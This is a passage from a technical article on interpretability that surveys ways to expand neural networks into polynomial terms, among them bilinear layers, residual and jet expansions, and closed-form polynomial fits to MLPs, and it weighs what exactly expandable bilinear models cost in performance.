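Riggs maintains that RMSNorm itself can be written as a tensor network, a set of small weight arrays joined by sums of products, but gives no derivation. For bilinear MLP layers, this is true if the network may output a fraction. Write the stream as p/q, where p is a vector and q is a number that starts at 1. Substituting this into r + B(r, r)/m(r) and clearing the fractions gives

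new p = M p + q B(p, p)

new q = M q, with M = (p₁² + … + p_d²)/d + εq²

The computation now uses only sums and products. At (3, 1), M is 5, the new p is (15, 5) + (20, 8) = (35, 13), and the new q is 5, so p/q is (7, 2.6), as before. If the model normalises once more before the logits, it only divides by another positive number, so p alone determines the ranking of the logits.

However, this form is much less useful for path expansion. The degree of p triples with each layer instead of doubling, so after twelve layers it is 531,441 instead of 4,096. Even the direct path is no longer simple, because in the numerator x is multiplied by the M of every layer, and these contain the outputs of all layers but the last.

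The construction also fails for bilinear attention. Three of a head's five inputs hold the stream of the token it attends to. Two of their square roots combine, but the third remains. Riggs's own models also normalise the queries and keys, a step Riggs concedes is not a tensor network. Each of the two scores has its own query and key, so each square root from this step appears only once and cannot combine with another.

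### Softmax

Softmax combines a division with an exponential. The series 1 + s + s²/2 + … converges to eˢ for every score s, but slowly when the score is large in magnitude. For a score of 10, the terms up to s¹⁰ supply only 58% of the total. For a score of −10, the same terms add up to about 1,343 instead of 0.00005. Each score is quadratic in the streams, so s¹⁰ has degree 20. The practical choices are therefore to fix the attention patterns or replace softmax.

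### Sorting terms by order instead of degree

A layer with an ordinary activation function has no degree, but one can still sort its terms by how strongly they depend on the size of the layers' outputs. *On residual network depth* multiplies every layer's output by a number λ, so that a block computes x + λF(x), and expands n such blocks in powers of λ. Its Residual Expansion Theorem gives

x + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ(x) + λ² Σ_{i<j} Fⱼ′(x)Fᵢ(x) + …

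The first-order terms are the outputs the blocks would have if each were applied to the original input. In the second-order terms, Fⱼ′(x) is the matrix of derivatives of block j at x. Multiplying it by Fᵢ(x) estimates how much block j's output changes when block i's output is added to its input. This product differs from the result of passing block i's output through block j.

The paper writes the series out only to second order. Continuing the same calculation, the third-order part is

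Σ_{i<j<k} Fₖ′Fⱼ′Fᵢ + ½ Σ_{i,j<k} Fₖ″[Fᵢ, Fⱼ]

For a bilinear layer F(x) = B(x, x), the derivative terms are F′(x)v = 2B(x, v) and F″[u, v] = 2B(u, v). The second-order terms are the cubic paths 2Bⱼ(x, Bᵢ(x, x)). The third-order terms are the two kinds of quartic path, the lopsided 4Bₖ(x, Bⱼ(x, Bᵢ(x, x))) and the balanced Bₖ(Bᵢ(x, x), Bⱼ(x, x)). Without biases, a term's order is always its degree minus one, because each multiplication contributes one factor of λ. L layers reach degree 2^L, so the series ends at order 2^L − 1. This rule fails with biases, because a linear part λAx has order 1 and degree 1.

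For other activations, the series is infinite and may not converge. Swish multiplies x by a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and its Taylor series around zero converges only for inputs between −π and π. ReLU is worse because its series can converge to the wrong value. At an input of −0.1, all its derivatives are zero, so its Taylor series there gives zero at every order. If an earlier block adds 1 to that input, the series still gives zero, but the true output is 0.9.

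### What the branch scale does in training

*On residual network depth* proposes that deep residual networks need normalisation because the number of terms of order k grows roughly like nᵏ/k!. The paper tests this with image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 at different values of λ. Each block had two convolutions with a ReLU between them.

| Test accuracy | 10 blocks | 100 blocks | 1,000 blocks |
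|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, batch normalisation | 90.0% | 89.0% | 88.3% |
| λ = 1, no normalisation | 85.2% | did not train | did not train |
| λ = 1/n, no normalisation | 87.9% | 87.5% | 81.5% |
| λ = 1/√n, no normalisation | 88.0% | 89.0% | 86.8% |

The networks with 1,000 blocks had half as many channels, so the columns are not fully comparable. Within each column, scaling allows stable training without normalisation, and 1/√n does better than 1/n. The suggested explanation is that 1/n suppresses the high orders too much. With 1/n, the terms of order k shrink like 1/k!, and with 1/√n they are n^(k/2) times larger. This is plausible, but nobody tested it by removing the high orders from a trained network.

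The 1/k! factor would not carry over to bilinear networks, where one layer can appear several times in a tree. With twelve layers and λ = 1/12, the coefficients add up to 0.92 for all cubic paths and 0.80 for all quartic paths. The paper's lower counts would give 0.46 and 0.13. A scale of 1/n therefore stops the low-degree coefficients from growing with depth, but the higher-degree terms become small only if the inputs or the layers' weights are also small.

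In a second experiment with 16 blocks, accuracy rose with λ until training failed above 1/√n. The output's sensitivity to small changes in the input first rose with λ and then fell, so a network that gives high-order terms more weight can still compute a smoother function.

### Jet expansions

The series above expands every block around the same point, x. The weighted Taylor expansions of Chen and colleagues, called jet expansions, use several points at once. Their smallest example has two blocks and computes

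x + F₁(x) + F₂(x + F₁(x))

To split the last term, they expand F₂ once around x and once around F₁(x), then take a weighted average of the two expansions. Keeping only the constant term of each expansion gives the four paths x, F₁(x), wF₂(x) and (1 − w)F₂(F₁(x)), plus a remainder. They handle the final normalisation with another expansion of the same kind.

In the two-layer bilinear example without normalisation, F₂(x) is (1, 3) and F₂(F₁(x)) is (64, 160). With equal weights, these two paths add up to (32.5, 81.5), while the second layer outputs (81, 207). Adding the first-order terms raises the estimate to (48.5, 125.5). No choice of weights makes the constant terms match this output, because it is the sum of F₂(x), F₂(F₁(x)) and the cubic term (16, 44), and a weighted average of the first two can't exceed the larger one.

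Chen and colleagues therefore describe jets as a way to rewrite a network and do not promise a good approximation. The advantage of jets is that they work on existing models without any training data. In one application, they kept only the paths that bypass attention, so the output depends on a single token, and evaluated them for the whole vocabulary. This gives a probability for each pair of adjacent tokens, based on those paths alone. They then added up the probabilities of pairs from a list of toxic expressions, both for Llama-2-7B and for its chat version, which its developers had trained further with human feedback.

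The chat version scored 0 on ToxiGen, a standard toxicity test, compared with 21.25 for the original. But the probability of toxic pairs fell by only 2%, from 0.03445 to 0.03377. Chen and colleagues conclude that the chat model's toxic knowledge was still there but hidden. The model's behaviour on the most provocative prompts supports this, since it produced toxic text 84% of the time, compared with 88% for the original. The pair probabilities alone are weaker evidence because they leave out any suppression that works through attention.

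Their tests on individual components gave mixed results. They used short paths to guess the roles of four attention heads in OLMo-7B, such as composing dates, and then removed each head. The relevant logits fell every time, but the drops ranged from 0.157 to only 0.0001.

### Fitting a polynomial to an ordinary MLP

One can also replace an MLP with the polynomial that comes closest to it on average. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, calculate this polynomial directly from the weights, assuming normally distributed inputs. The input y of each hidden unit is then normally distributed too. For an activation function φ, the linear fit needs the covariance between φ(y) and each network input xⱼ, and a result called Stein's lemma gives it as

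Cov(φ(y), xⱼ) = Cov(y, xⱼ) · E[φ′(y)]

where E stands for the average. For ReLU, E[φ′(y)] is simply the probability that the unit is active. The quadratic fit also needs averages of φ(y)xⱼxₖ. Writing xⱼ and xₖ as linear functions of y plus noise that is independent of φ(y) reduces these to averages over y alone. The method extends to gated layers and to any degree.

The best quadratic approximation to a single ReLU with a standard normal input y is about 0.2 + 0.5y + 0.2y². It explains 96.7% of the variance, compared with 73% for the best straight line. But it is badly wrong far from zero, giving about 15 instead of 0 at y = −10.

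Belrose and Rigg tested the method on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on handwritten digits. On artificial inputs with the digits' means and covariances, the quadratic fit explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs even at the end of training. The exact formula for the quadratic fit on those inputs required too much computation, so they started from the formula for standard normal inputs and finished the fit by gradient descent. The linear fit got sharply worse between about 500 and 4,000 training steps while the quadratic fit hardly changed, which suggests that the network was learning mostly quadratic features then.

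The fits also capture something the network uses. When Belrose and Rigg removed the four most important directions of the linear fit from the images, the original network's accuracy fell below 50%. Removing all ten reduced it almost to chance, although people could still read the digits.

These results come from a single layer on an easy task. In a deep network, the error of each fit changes the inputs of the next layer, and those inputs needn't be normally distributed. Transformer MLPs may also be harder to fit, since adding a rank-16 bilinear layer to a linear fit improved it only slightly.

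Even perfect fits would not shorten the full expansion of a deep network. In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reportedly tried to interpret ordinary networks by splitting them into terms of different order, but failed because the number of terms grew exponentially. Redwood never published the work, and this account comes second-hand from Riggs, who attributes it to Shlegeris and Greenblatt in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. It is unclear whether Redwood tried keeping only the low-order terms.

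### What bilinear models cost

If approximations are this awkward, it may be better to train models that expand exactly, provided they perform well enough. Pearce and colleagues compared three kinds of MLP layer in a six-layer transformer with about 30 million parameters, trained on children's stories. ReGLU and SwiGLU are gated linear units that use ReLU and Swish. The table shows the final loss, where lower is better:

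| Held equal | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes through the data to match the bilinear model, but each pass took longer, so there is almost no difference when both models train for the same amount of time. Pearce and colleagues note that faster implementations could change this.

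They also converted TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model that uses SwiGLU. The Swish function in SwiGLU is x · sigmoid(βx). When β = 0, the sigmoid is always ½ and the layer becomes bilinear. They lowered β to zero over 120 million tokens of text, then trained for another 280 million. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same extra training with its activation unchanged, and the gap was still shrinking. At that gap, the converted model assigns the correct next token about 5% less probability on average. The conversion used about 0.013% as many tokens as the model's original training.

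In 2026, Riggs also tested replacing softmax attention with bilinear attention, training four language models of about 500 million parameters on web text. Each model combined either bilinear or SwiGLU MLP layers with either bilinear or softmax attention, and Riggs measured how much data it needed to reach a loss of 3.0. The choice of MLP layer made almost no difference. The fully bilinear model needed about 4% more data than the standard model, which used SwiGLU and softmax attention. It also had about 10% more parameters, because bilinear attention needs two sets of queries and keys.

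In earlier runs with smaller models, the bilinear versions did much worse. Riggs suspects that the training settings at that size favoured softmax, so the improvement at 500 million parameters may not be a scaling trend. The comparison also assumes equal speed per step, although softmax attention ran faster because it had optimised code. Overall, Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax.

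Bilinear attention could require less computation on long texts. The product of two scores, (q₁·k₁)(q₂·k₂), equals a single dot product between two longer vectors. One contains every product of an entry of q₁ and an entry of q₂, and the other contains the same products for k₁ and k₂. The model can therefore combine keys with values in a running sum instead of comparing every pair of tokens. If each query has 128 entries, this saves computation for texts longer than about 16,000 tokens. Beyond that length, the rank of a bilinear attention pattern also has a limit that softmax patterns don't have, so bilinear attention may be less flexible.

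None of these comparisons measures the full loss in performance from making a model exactly expandable. The models of Pearce and colleagues keep softmax attention, and Riggs's models keep RMSNorm and normalised queries and keys. The language model of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues is polynomial apart from its single scale, but it has only 2.9 million parameters and no MLP layers. They argue that such models would be useful for interpretability research even if they never matched standard ones. The benefit is also uncertain so far. Riggs recommends bilinear models for studies below a billion parameters, but reports being unable to interpret one the size of GPT-2 small.
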